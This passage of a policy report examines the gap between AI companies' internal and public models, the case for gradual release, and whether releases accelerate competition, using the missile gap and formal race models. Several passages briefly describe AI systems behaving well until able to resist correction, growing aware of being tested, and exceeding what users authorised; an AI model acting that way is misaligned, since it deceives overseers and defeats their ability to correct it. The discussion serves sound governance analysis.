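The lag before the public learns of a model's abilities matters when outsiders must make a decision during it, or when harm could begin before they have time to respond. With two months' warning of a model that finds unknown software flaws, a bank's security team could repair its most exposed systems first. Governments can also act within that time. The US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. A vote on an AI bill might go differently if legislators knew of a result a company planned to announce the following month.

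Slower decisions hardly depend on whether the strongest models are public. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double twelve times while a student finishes a four-year degree. A 2.5-month lag between internal and public models adds a little over half a doubling. The same goes for building a power station or reforming unemployment insurance, where uncertainty about the next decade is far greater than uncertainty about current internal models.

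Rules for internal use are different because they depend on knowing what companies do with their models. A legislator who believes that the risks begin at release will write a law about releases, even with up-to-date test scores. Stix and colleagues call the neglect of internal deployment "a serious blind spot". Correcting this neglect would require knowing how staff use the models, which newer benchmark results would not show and products reveal less about than other aspects of AI progress.

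### The missile gap

Secrecy can also lead outsiders to overestimate what is hidden. Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans were convinced that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. This belief began after Soviet engineers tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Americans could see that the missile worked, but not how many Soviet factories were building.

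In December 1957, US intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles within two or three years of fielding its first. They lacked evidence about actual production, so they largely estimated what Soviet industry could produce if it made missiles a top priority. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged high estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

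President Eisenhower doubted that there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. He had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed no large missile force, but citing them would have exposed the flights, and they covered only part of the country. His critics had many alarming estimates but no such photographs. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, won, and sped up American missile production in his first months in office. Meanwhile, spy satellites had begun to photograph far more Soviet territory. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant that the United States was ahead.

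Outsiders who see a striking result from an AI company have to guess what else it has, and they are tempted to guess too high. The company may profit if investors do. Even insiders can be too impressed, as some of Anthropic's staff were by Mythos Preview's research. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, so readers who took that scenario as a timetable expected slightly faster progress than has occurred. Rumours about unreleased models cause further errors.

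A release usually exposes an exaggeration about AI much sooner than satellites exposed the missile gap. If a company hints at an impressive model in March and sells it in May, customers can test it themselves. Outsiders could not test Khrushchev's missiles this way. The missile gap is therefore a better guide to models that companies never release, or release only with their most impressive abilities blocked, because exaggerations about those models can go uncorrected for years.

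### Two countries with the same lag

Suppose two countries know equally little about internal models. In both, the best public model completes ten-hour tasks half the time, and the best internal model, which is 2.5 months ahead, completes tasks of about fifteen hours at the same rate. Each government is writing an AI law that will take effect in eighteen months. One government follows the trend in task length over several years, while the other looks only at the latest product.

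Lawmakers who judge AI by current public products write their law for models that can handle ten-hour tasks. If task length doubles every four months, the public model will handle tasks of about 230 hours by the time the law takes effect, and the internal one about 350. The law will be out of date by a factor of 23 for the public model alone, and hidden models add a factor of only 1.5. Lawmakers who follow the trend expect the 230 hours and can add 2.5 months of progress to account for the internal model's lead. They might be wrong about the trend. If task length doubled every seven months instead, the public model would reach only about 59 hours, and their forecast would be nearly four times too high. Those who looked only at current products would still have underestimated the public model by a factor of six.

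The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of government testing of more than 30 AI systems. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that take a person an hour or more; by mid-2025 they did so over 40% of the time. The length of hacking tasks they could complete was doubling about every eight months. The institute called that an upper bound on the doubling time, and hacking ability has grown faster since. The report focuses on released models and covers the period up to October 2025, but a reader could infer more from it about what companies had internally at the end of that year than from using a chatbot.

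Outsiders can find information that would correct their picture of AI, but they may not use it. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts could look up the growth in time horizons, yet they still forecast the old pace. Among panellists who rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their ratings by 0.20 levels and superforecasters by 0.39, while the public's moved by 0.07. Congressional staff may have too much to follow. Keeping Pace, a newsletter about AI in Congress, counted three product announcements from Anthropic in ten days of April 2026, with OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek close behind, and said new capabilities were arriving faster than most people could track.

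Even a government that carefully tracks the trend in public models can misjudge the speed of AI progress if the lag between internal and public models is growing. Public progress moves at the speed of internal progress multiplied by one minus the rate at which the lag lengthens. If companies held each model back longer than the last, so that the lag grew by half a month every month, from 2.5 months to 8.5 over a year, public progress would run at half the internal speed. The government would see AI slowing down and might postpone its law while the capability gap widened. If companies stopped releasing better models altogether, public scores would stop rising, and the government could not tell from them whether research had stalled or continued internally. It would need dates or test results for the internal models.

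## The argument that gradual release helps society adapt

If companies released each new model soon after training it, officials and voters could see the progress for themselves, and governments would depend less on reports about internal models. This is part of the case for gradual release. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment, and the idea grew out of a model that the company at first refused to release.

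### From GPT-2 to limits on superintelligence

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), but released only a version 8% of the size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company knew that some researchers could build their own copy, but hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss the consequences.

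In May OpenAI adopted a "staged release" of GPT-2. It would publish larger versions one at a time to "give people time to assess the properties of these models" and study the effects of each before publishing the next. It released a medium-sized version that month, a larger one in August and the full model in November. Selected partners studied the bigger versions in the meantime, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* summarises their findings. In a Cornell study, people rated the credibility of the medium version's text at 6.07 out of 10, the larger version's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91, so OpenAI concluded that going from the larger version to the full model added little risk. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda.

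OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean its caution had worked or that GPT-2 had never been very dangerous, and the trial gave no way to tell which. Other developers had also released larger models before November. OpenAI completed the stages anyway to give the field a full test case.

By 2023 OpenAI had turned the experiment into a general policy. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* defined AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans and argued that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". It said a gradual transition would let people try the systems, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes were low. OpenAI would change its plans significantly if the harms of release, such as helping malicious actors, began to outweigh the benefits. It also expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly, even if the early ones were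 slow.

Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a different account of the company's history, saying it had been so careful with GPT-2 because it then expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. The document argues that if progress is continuous, developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, who worked on GPT-2's release and later headed policy research at OpenAI, rejected this account. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as calling the GPT-2 launch "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and reports him saying that none of the caution was based on expecting a leap.

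Brundage and OpenAI disagree about what gradual release means. Brundage thinks it includes holding a model back while the evidence comes in. He read OpenAI's new version as permission to keep releasing models unless somebody proves that danger is imminent. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) stood by the company's view and called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", though he credited that fear with leading OpenAI to the strategy. He wrote that society "needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability".

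OpenAI has since supplemented gradual release with proposals to slow or limit AI development. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development so that society can keep pace. On 30 November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman said that month that it would be "very bad" if the world treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

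### What the argument assumes

The argument needs five premises:

1. Release shows people what a model can do.
2. People and institutions change their minds more through using a model than through reading about it.
3. They can adapt before the next model arrives.
4. The steps between models stay small.
5. Society can undo the harm from any one step.

Premises 1 and 2 are about awareness, and the others are about whether awareness helps, since a society could know exactly what was coming and still respond too slowly.

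### What people learned from ChatGPT

Release lets people find out what a model can do, but most don't look very hard. OpenAI released models throughout the three years after ChatGPT's launch, yet at the end of that time its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described the gap between how most people used AI and what it could do as "immense". The company wrote that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search.

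Even expert users can miss what a released model makes possible. GPT-4 could usefully work through a problem in writing before answering, and Pachocki says this ability motivated the training that produced reasoning models. The public had GPT-4 for eighteen months before OpenAI released a preview of o1.

ChatGPT is the best evidence that using a model changes people's minds, although some of the capability behind it was already available. Approved developers had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021. In January 2022 it made InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, the default for developers. ChatGPT ran on a newer model, GPT-3.5, and was better at conversation. Buck and Anders recall that its launch surprised even people who had already talked to similar chatbots and people who had worked on ChatGPT itself. Those who built it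 knew the model well, so they were presumably surprised mostly by the reaction to it.

Public awareness jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which combined a capable model with a free web page that anyone could use without instructions. An easy web page had not been enough by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that in May 2019 a developer named Adam King put the newly released GPT-2 models on a site called TalktoTransformer. Public awareness did not jump in the same way then. GPT-2's writing became incoherent after a few paragraphs. GPT-3 was much better, but OpenAI offered it mainly to developers. A company that sells a new model only to programmers may therefore release it without informing many people.

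It is harder to tell whether using a model persuades people more than reports about it do. Many people must have heard about ChatGPT from the news or from friends before they tried it, so the effect of using it is hard to separate from the effect of hearing about it. Members of Congress were worried about Mythos Preview without being able to use it. A proper test would give one group of officials a new model and another group only its evaluation results, then compare what each group expected of the next model. Without such a test, ChatGPT's release shows at most that a good product reaches people whom technical reports do not.

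### How fast institutions respond

The responses to ChatGPT took anywhere from a month to almost three years.

| Response | Date | Time after ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's public schools block ChatGPT on their devices and networks | January 2023 | 1 month |
| Italy's data protection authority halts the service over privacy | March 2023 | 4 months |
| OpenAI restores it in Italy after changing its privacy notices and controls | April 2023 | 5 months |
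| Samsung bans generative AI tools after staff upload confidential code | May 2023 | 5 months |
| New York City's schools drop their ban | May 2023 | 5 months |
| China's rules for public generative AI services take effect | August 2023 | 8 months |
| The EU's AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | 20 months |
| The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models begin to apply | August 2025 | 32 months |

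Bans came quickly because a single office could order them. The Italian case best supports gradual release because a regulator saw a product, objected, and got changes within a month. The European law was slow even though the European Commission had proposed it nineteen months before ChatGPT. The proposal had no special duties for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. By the time those duties applied, OpenAI had released GPT-4, o1 and o3.

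Technical defences can also go out of date. In 2019 OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the text written by the full GPT-2, and warned that larger models would be harder to detect. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, it released a new detector for text from various AI models. In OpenAI's tests, it caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, if one school essay in ten was machine-written, about three in four of the flagged essays would have been written by students themselves. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because it was too inaccurate. The two detection rates come from different tests and aren't strictly comparable, but four years after OpenAI's warning, teachers still didn't have a detector they could rely on.

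More frequent releases would not have given these institutions more time. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) during the T months an institution takes to respond, however many releases the company makes in that time. With a doubling every four months and releases six weeks apart, task length grows only about 1.3 times between releases, but a school system that takes a year to rewrite its rules will finish when models can do tasks eight times as long. For a legislature that takes 32 months, the factor would be 256, if the trend lasted that long. At the older pace of a doubling every seven months, the factors would be about 3 and 24.

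Defenders of gradual release can reply that secrecy would be worse, because institutions would start responding later and take just as long. That is a good reason to release the same model earlier rather than later, but it doesn't show that early release gives institutions enough time.

OpenAI has more or less conceded this for the case of very rapid progress. In its November 2025 statement, it said ordinary policy would work if AI spreads like earlier technologies. If superintelligence instead arrives at unprecedented speed, OpenAI expected typical regulation not to achieve much either, and wanted companies to work closely with governments and their safety institutes. Its April 2026 policy proposals, which *OpenAI industrial policy for the intelligence age* reproduces, start from the view that "incremental policy updates won't be enough". Slowing development, as Altman and Pachocki suggested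 in June, would lengthen D and so give a slow legislature a better chance.

### Whether the steps stay small

OpenAI could choose how large a step each GPT-2 release would be because it had already trained all the versions. Today, the size of the step to a new model depends on how training turns out. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that OpenAI was in this position, since new systems might differ a great deal from old ones.

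OpenAI's figures support Trager's doubt. Pachocki reports that log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. Nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* relays his account that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year. After an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

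These measurements come from one company, and Pachocki uses them to argue for common limits. But if he is right, a company could make small, regular improvements on its own main measure and still surprise everyone, including its own staff.

Holding back a model out of caution can also widen the gap in capability between public releases. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. The next version to reach customers was GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI was probably right to withhold the earlier model, but this gave people one fewer intermediate model to learn from. A company could make up for this by releasing more intermediate versions, if it has them and they pass its safety tests.

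### Harm that a company cannot take back

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, but it cannot recall a model whose weights anyone may have downloaded, such as GPT-2. Switching a model off also does not undo harm people have already done with it, such as stealing data. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose harmful abilities "to the real world before being fully mitigated".

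The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, objects to any learning by deployment when the stakes are this high. Its *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* starts from the same uncertainty that OpenAI cites. It argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence causes extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it without causing extinction.

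OpenAI in effect replies that weaker systems let people make mistakes while the harm is small, and so avoid having only one chance to get it right. This argument depends on weak models failing in the same ways as strong ones. If they do, people can learn something from each release about the next. But if a strong model might behave well until it was able to resist correction, a long record of harmless releases would be falsely reassuring. OpenAI has itself called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

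In its 2025 statement, OpenAI says that if a model's risks outweigh its benefits, the company might test it in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools and technologies the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. Each option reduces risk by giving the public less of the experience that gradual release was supposed to provide.

### Who decides on the next step

The company that profits from a release also decides whether it is safe. In 2023 OpenAI pointed to its cap on shareholders' returns, which was meant to remove the profit incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. It gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025, and by November 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, told Nolan that OpenAI's statement on safety felt like "marketing".

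OpenAI has sometimes stopped even when doing so cost it money. It paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra while competing fiercely with Anthropic for business customers. But outsiders can't learn from these decisions how the company decided the cases they never heard about.

Outside assessors could help with that. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work within the company to evaluate its models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring. This pilot addresses only part of the objection. The assessors can tell OpenAI whether a model is safe to run, but OpenAI does not list among the things they evaluate whether schools, courts or software companies have adapted to the previous model. By contrast,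 OpenAI planned to study the effects of each stage of GPT-2's release before moving to the next.

### Preparing defenders without a public launch

Much of what OpenAI learned from GPT-2 came from partners who had the larger versions before the public did. OpenAI concluded in its report on the trial that both the staged release and these partnerships were worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review. Limited release might therefore provide most of the benefits of gradual release at less risk.

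Gradual release can probably help society deal with software flaws, because it gives people who can repair a system a head start over most attackers. OpenAI first limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities, as Ruberry reports, much as Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview. In December OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division offered eligible customers up to $25 million in credits to use a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

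In August, Altman rejected on principle the idea of reserving powerful models for "a chosen few", according to Benzinga's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be ‘Generally Available’* (2026). He and Pachocki had argued in June that concentrated power makes societies fragile. Limited release also has a practical problem, because a company can invite only the defenders it knows about, and a small hospital may not be among them. Limited release can prepare a bank for a hacking model, but it won't help teachers work out what homework is still worth setting, because changes in teaching or hiring require millions of people to adapt rather than a short list of defenders.

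### If the strongest models stayed internal

OpenAI and Anthropic staff have discussed keeping future frontier models inside the companies, or halting training of more advanced ones, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian account of the Axios reporting. Neither company has announced such a decision for its next generation of models. If they kept those models internal, they could continue releasing weaker ones every few weeks, and customers would see little change.

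Those weaker models would still be informative where the internal ones were just better at the same things and outsiders knew roughly how far ahead they were. A user who sees a model manage ten-hour programming tasks can guess that a stronger one manages longer tasks. Such guesses fail for abilities that appear suddenly. Someone using OpenAI's model from before the upgrade to 0.76 would have had little reason to expect the run of mathematical results that followed. They also fail for abilities that the company blocks in the public version, such as Astra's advanced hacking. Products made with an internal model, such as a new drug, would reveal even less about what else the model can do.

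To keep the benefits of gradual release, companies would have to treat each new internal model as a separate step. They would need to tell the public when staff began using it and publish test results for any capabilities the released version lacks. Some outsiders would need to use it on problems they choose, because a demonstration shows only what the company has picked. The hardest requirement would be waiting before building the next model, especially when the current one is speeding up the company's own research. Without that wait, institutions would be responding to a model the company had already replaced.

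OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would hold development at successive capability thresholds until companies showed sufficient safeguards, whether or not they planned to release anything. But Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether developers can still monitor their models. A company could meet those criteria while the public knew nothing about the model.

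## Whether public releases speed up the race

The case for gradual release assumes that releasing a model does not speed up work on the next one. If rivals respond to a release by spending more or cutting their testing short, schools and legislatures hear about the technology sooner but have less time before stronger models arrive. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022 partly because of this worry.

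### How a release can hasten rivals

A release proves that something is possible. Researchers abandon many ideas that fail at first, and a competitor's success shows them which ones deserve more time and computing power. A release can also reveal the method, through a technical paper, the model's behaviour or its weights if the company publishes them. Rivals can train their own models on the released model's answers, which researchers call distillation. A popular product also draws investors to the whole field and pushes competitors to release their own products sooner to protect their sales.

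Most of these mechanisms don't require public access.

| Mechanism | Public release | Announcement without access | Leak or rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of possibility | Yes | Yes, if rivals believe it | Weaker, because rivals can't check it |
| Clues to the method | Some, and many more with open weights | Only what the company discloses | Only if technical details get out |
| Outputs to copy | Yes | Very few | No, unless someone steals the weights |
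| Investment | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Commercial pressure | Yes | Yes, if rivals expect a product | Yes, if rivals expect a product |

Of the ways a public release can speed up the race, distillation is the only one that a company can largely prevent just by keeping a model internal. Whether it can prevent the others depends on how well it keeps the secret.

A release also brings in revenue that pays for the developer's next model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since the general release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. But many of the people Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out that serving customers takes computing power that researchers could have used. A release can therefore slow its own developer in the short run while speeding up other developers.

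### The first Claude and ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just finished training the first Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to keep testing the chatbot internally because he did not want to set off a race, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he has since called the decision "very commercially expensive".

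Anthropic withheld its model, but the race began anyway, and the model may have helped start it. Inside Retail, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as they could. One employee remembered having two weeks. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November.

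If that account is right, a rumour about a model that no customer could use brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months. The account rests on anonymous recollections, and OpenAI might have moved the date for other reasons. The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* says that Altman wanted to beat competitors and also to see how people would use the product. OpenAI already had the technology and several chat projects under way, so it had little to learn from Anthropic about building a chatbot. The rumour would mainly have added commercial pressure.

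Google's response to ChatGPT followed the same pattern. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Google had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 without making it generally available, so its researchers already knew such a model was possible before ChatGPT came out. Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, a day after Google announced Bard. Microsoft's announcement is weaker evidence of a race between developers, because Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and the chatbot ran on an OpenAI model.

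ChatGPT clearly hastened these launches, but it is harder to say whether it hastened research. When a company releases a model it already has, the best public model gets closer to the best internal one, but the internal one does not improve. Any speedup in research would have to come from what followed the release, above all the investment that paid for larger training runs. Perrigo describes a frenzy of hype and investment that reshaped the industry, but some of that money would presumably have come anyway when OpenAI released GPT-4, or when another company released a good chatbot.

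It is unclear what would have happened if Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022. The frenzy might have started a few months earlier, or Claude might have drawn much less attention because few people had heard of Anthropic. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected withholding it was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

### o1 and the reasoning models that followed

OpenAI's o1 introduced an ability that rivals' products lacked, so its release is a better test of whether releases help competitors' research. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, with open weights, a little over four months later, in January 2025. Anthropic followed in February with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

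Cloutier and colleagues compared the models on benchmarks from the period, scaling scores so that the best result on each benchmark counted as 100. R1 started 12.1 points behind o1-preview. An updated version closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out. Epoch AI scores the updated R1 at 142.2 on the ECI and the full version of o1 at 142.7, and the difference is far smaller than the margin of error.

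The order of events fits the idea that other companies learned the approach from o1. But Cloutier and colleagues also write that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was already publishing research on test-time compute, the idea behind o1, which means giving a model more computation to work out an answer. Four months would have been very little time for a company starting from nothing. OpenAI also showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, which left rivals with less to copy.

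The rumours about Q* offer a rough comparison. No rival released a model like o1 in the ten months between those rumours and o1-preview, but DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1-preview. A working product may therefore have helped rivals more than the rumours did, by proving that the approach was worth a large investment. However, the approach was also maturing across the field during those ten months, and R1 might have appeared in early 2025 without o1. DeepSeek's internal records could help settle this if they showed when the company started the project and whether it assigned more computing power to it after o1-preview came out.

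R1 probably did more than o1 to spread the method. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone could download the model, study it and train it further. OpenAI had kept o1's weights and raw reasoning private.

Rivals have since caught up with leading models faster. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took 4.8 months to pass the benchmark score of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Better distillation could explain the faster pace, but so could more computing power or more skilled staff. The scores may also overstate how far rivals have caught up, because developers can train models specifically for well-known benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 to the open model Kimi K3 for their own work, although K3 scores higher in their comparison.

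### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the model completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. In AISI's first published result, GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. By then a newer version of Mythos Preview had reached 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with any confidence.

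OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, which is far too little time to train and test a frontier model. OpenAI must therefore have developed the model's hacking ability independently of the announcement, although the announcement could have affected the launch date. Progress was already fast before either model was public knowledge. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both models then exceeded that trend.

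Anthropic's decision thus kept this level of hacking ability from the public for about two weeks. When AISI's results came out, Willison (2026) remarked that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos and, unlike Mythos, generally available. If competitors are about to reach an ability by themselves, one company can't do much to slow its spread, or to speed them up by releasing first. Even if Anthropic had put Mythos on sale on 7 April, OpenAI would have had GPT-5.5 at about the time it did.

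Companies further behind might have gained more, since they could have started distilling Mythos in April. A comparison between the two leading companies would not show that effect, or any influence Anthropic's announcement had on OpenAI's later models.

### A race between two teams

Since none of the three cases isolates the effect of a release, economists and philosophers have used simple models to work out what competitors should do when they learn about one another. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with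 probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Abandoning safety adds at most one point to a team's score, so when µ is large, capability usually matters more than recklessness.

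Take two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1. What they do depends on what they know.

If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount, x, raises a team's chance by x/µ, or x/2. Winning is worth s times e, which here equals s, so the expected benefit is sx/2. The cut also adds x/2 to the risk that the team wins and causes a disaster. The benefit is smaller than this added risk whenever s is below 1, so both teams choose complete safety and there is no disaster.

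If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. The formula gives each team a safety level equal to half its capability. The more capable team still wins, and the winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the probability of disaster is one in three.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to 1, which makes it fast enough that the second team would gain nothing by taking more risk. With e = 1, the leader is completely safe only if it leads by at least one point, which happens in a quarter of races. In the rest, it gives up some safety, and the overall probability of disaster is 5/12.

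| What the teams know | Probability of disaster, µ = 2 and e = 1 | Probability of disaster, µ = 1 and e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

In the second example, where capability counts for less and the teams are less hostile, making capabilities public lowers the probability of disaster from 56% to 42%. In the first example, it raises the probability from 33% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues note this reversal. Their firmest result is that the risk is never higher when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, than when they have private or public information. But AI companies that test their own models already have private information. A release or a leak mostly moves them towards public information, which in the model can either raise or lower the risk.

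### Why information sometimes lowers the risk

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck affect the outcome. A side that leads by d points after subtracting safety wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m·d)), where m is what they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1 points, a side wins 65% of the time if m is 6 and 55% of the time if m is 2. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100% and the model becomes Armstrong's.

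Public information then has two effects. Competitors who learn that they are far apart take fewer risks, while those who learn that they are close skimp on safety. The second effect is stronger in a highly decisive race, because a tiny advantage determines who wins. When luck matters more, skimping on safety raises a close competitor's chance of winning by only a few percentage points, so it has less reason to take the risk. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes safer than private information once m drops below about 6.

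In their historical examples, secrecy sometimes helps and sometimes does harm. Sputnik's launch showed the United States that it was in a close contest, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race. The missile gap is their example of dangerous secrecy. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't confirm it.

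Releasing an AI product first doesn't seem to give a company a decisive lead in the 2026 market. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025, and neither has driven the other out. Automated AI research could change that if the first company to achieve it could pull permanently ahead. Even a small lead would then be worth a great deal, and news that a rival was close would become more dangerous. Companies' beliefs about this matter as much as whether it is true. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model of the race to AGI in which the fear of coming second removes the benefit of waiting, however large the shared catastrophe would be.

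In these models, information means only knowledge of a rival's strength, but a release can also make the rival stronger by giving it a method or outputs to copy. In Armstrong's public case with e = 1, a leader that is 0.8 points ahead chooses a safety level of 80%. If its release helps the second team narrow that lead to 0.5, the leader's safety level drops to 50%. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a related danger in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. When competitors are only moderately hostile, the one behind avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up. Publishing test scores lets rivals see where they stand without giving them a method or outputs to copy.

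### When adaptation outweighs acceleration

The race models don't include timing or a public that could prepare, but a simple calculation can account for both. Suppose a release lets society start adapting L months earlier but also makes a dangerous future model arrive A months sooner. Society gains preparation time only if L is greater than A.

For ChatGPT, the head start L was about three and a half months if OpenAI would otherwise have launched in March 2023. If the dangerous model was four years away and the investment that ChatGPT attracted made progress 8% faster from then on, the model would arrive after about 44.4 months instead of 48, which would cancel the head start. An 8% increase seems small for such a large surge in investment, but nobody has measured the real effect.

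The answer depends on what would have happened without the release. If every company would otherwise have kept its chatbots internal for two years, L would be 24 months, and progress would have to double in speed to cancel the benefit. If a rival was going to launch a similar product the following week, both L and A would be close to zero, and the release would hardly matter. The Mythos case was closer to the second scenario.

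A release is most likely to help when leading rivals already have similar models and the public doesn't know it. The company can further limit how much the release speeds up the race by keeping the model's weights and detailed reasoning private. A release is less likely to help when the company is far ahead and would be giving the first proof that an approach works, especially if only specialists would learn much from the product. The release of o1 was closer to this second case than the release of ChatGPT was.

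Secrecy also offers little protection if competitors learn about a model and the public does not. In November 2022, OpenAI's leadership heard a rumour about Claude that legislators and teachers did not hear, which added pressure to the race without giving the public time to adapt. Once rivals know about a model, withholding it mainly protects its outputs and limits misuse. Announcing the model with test results would at least give officials some of what competitors have already heard.

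### Pacing development directly

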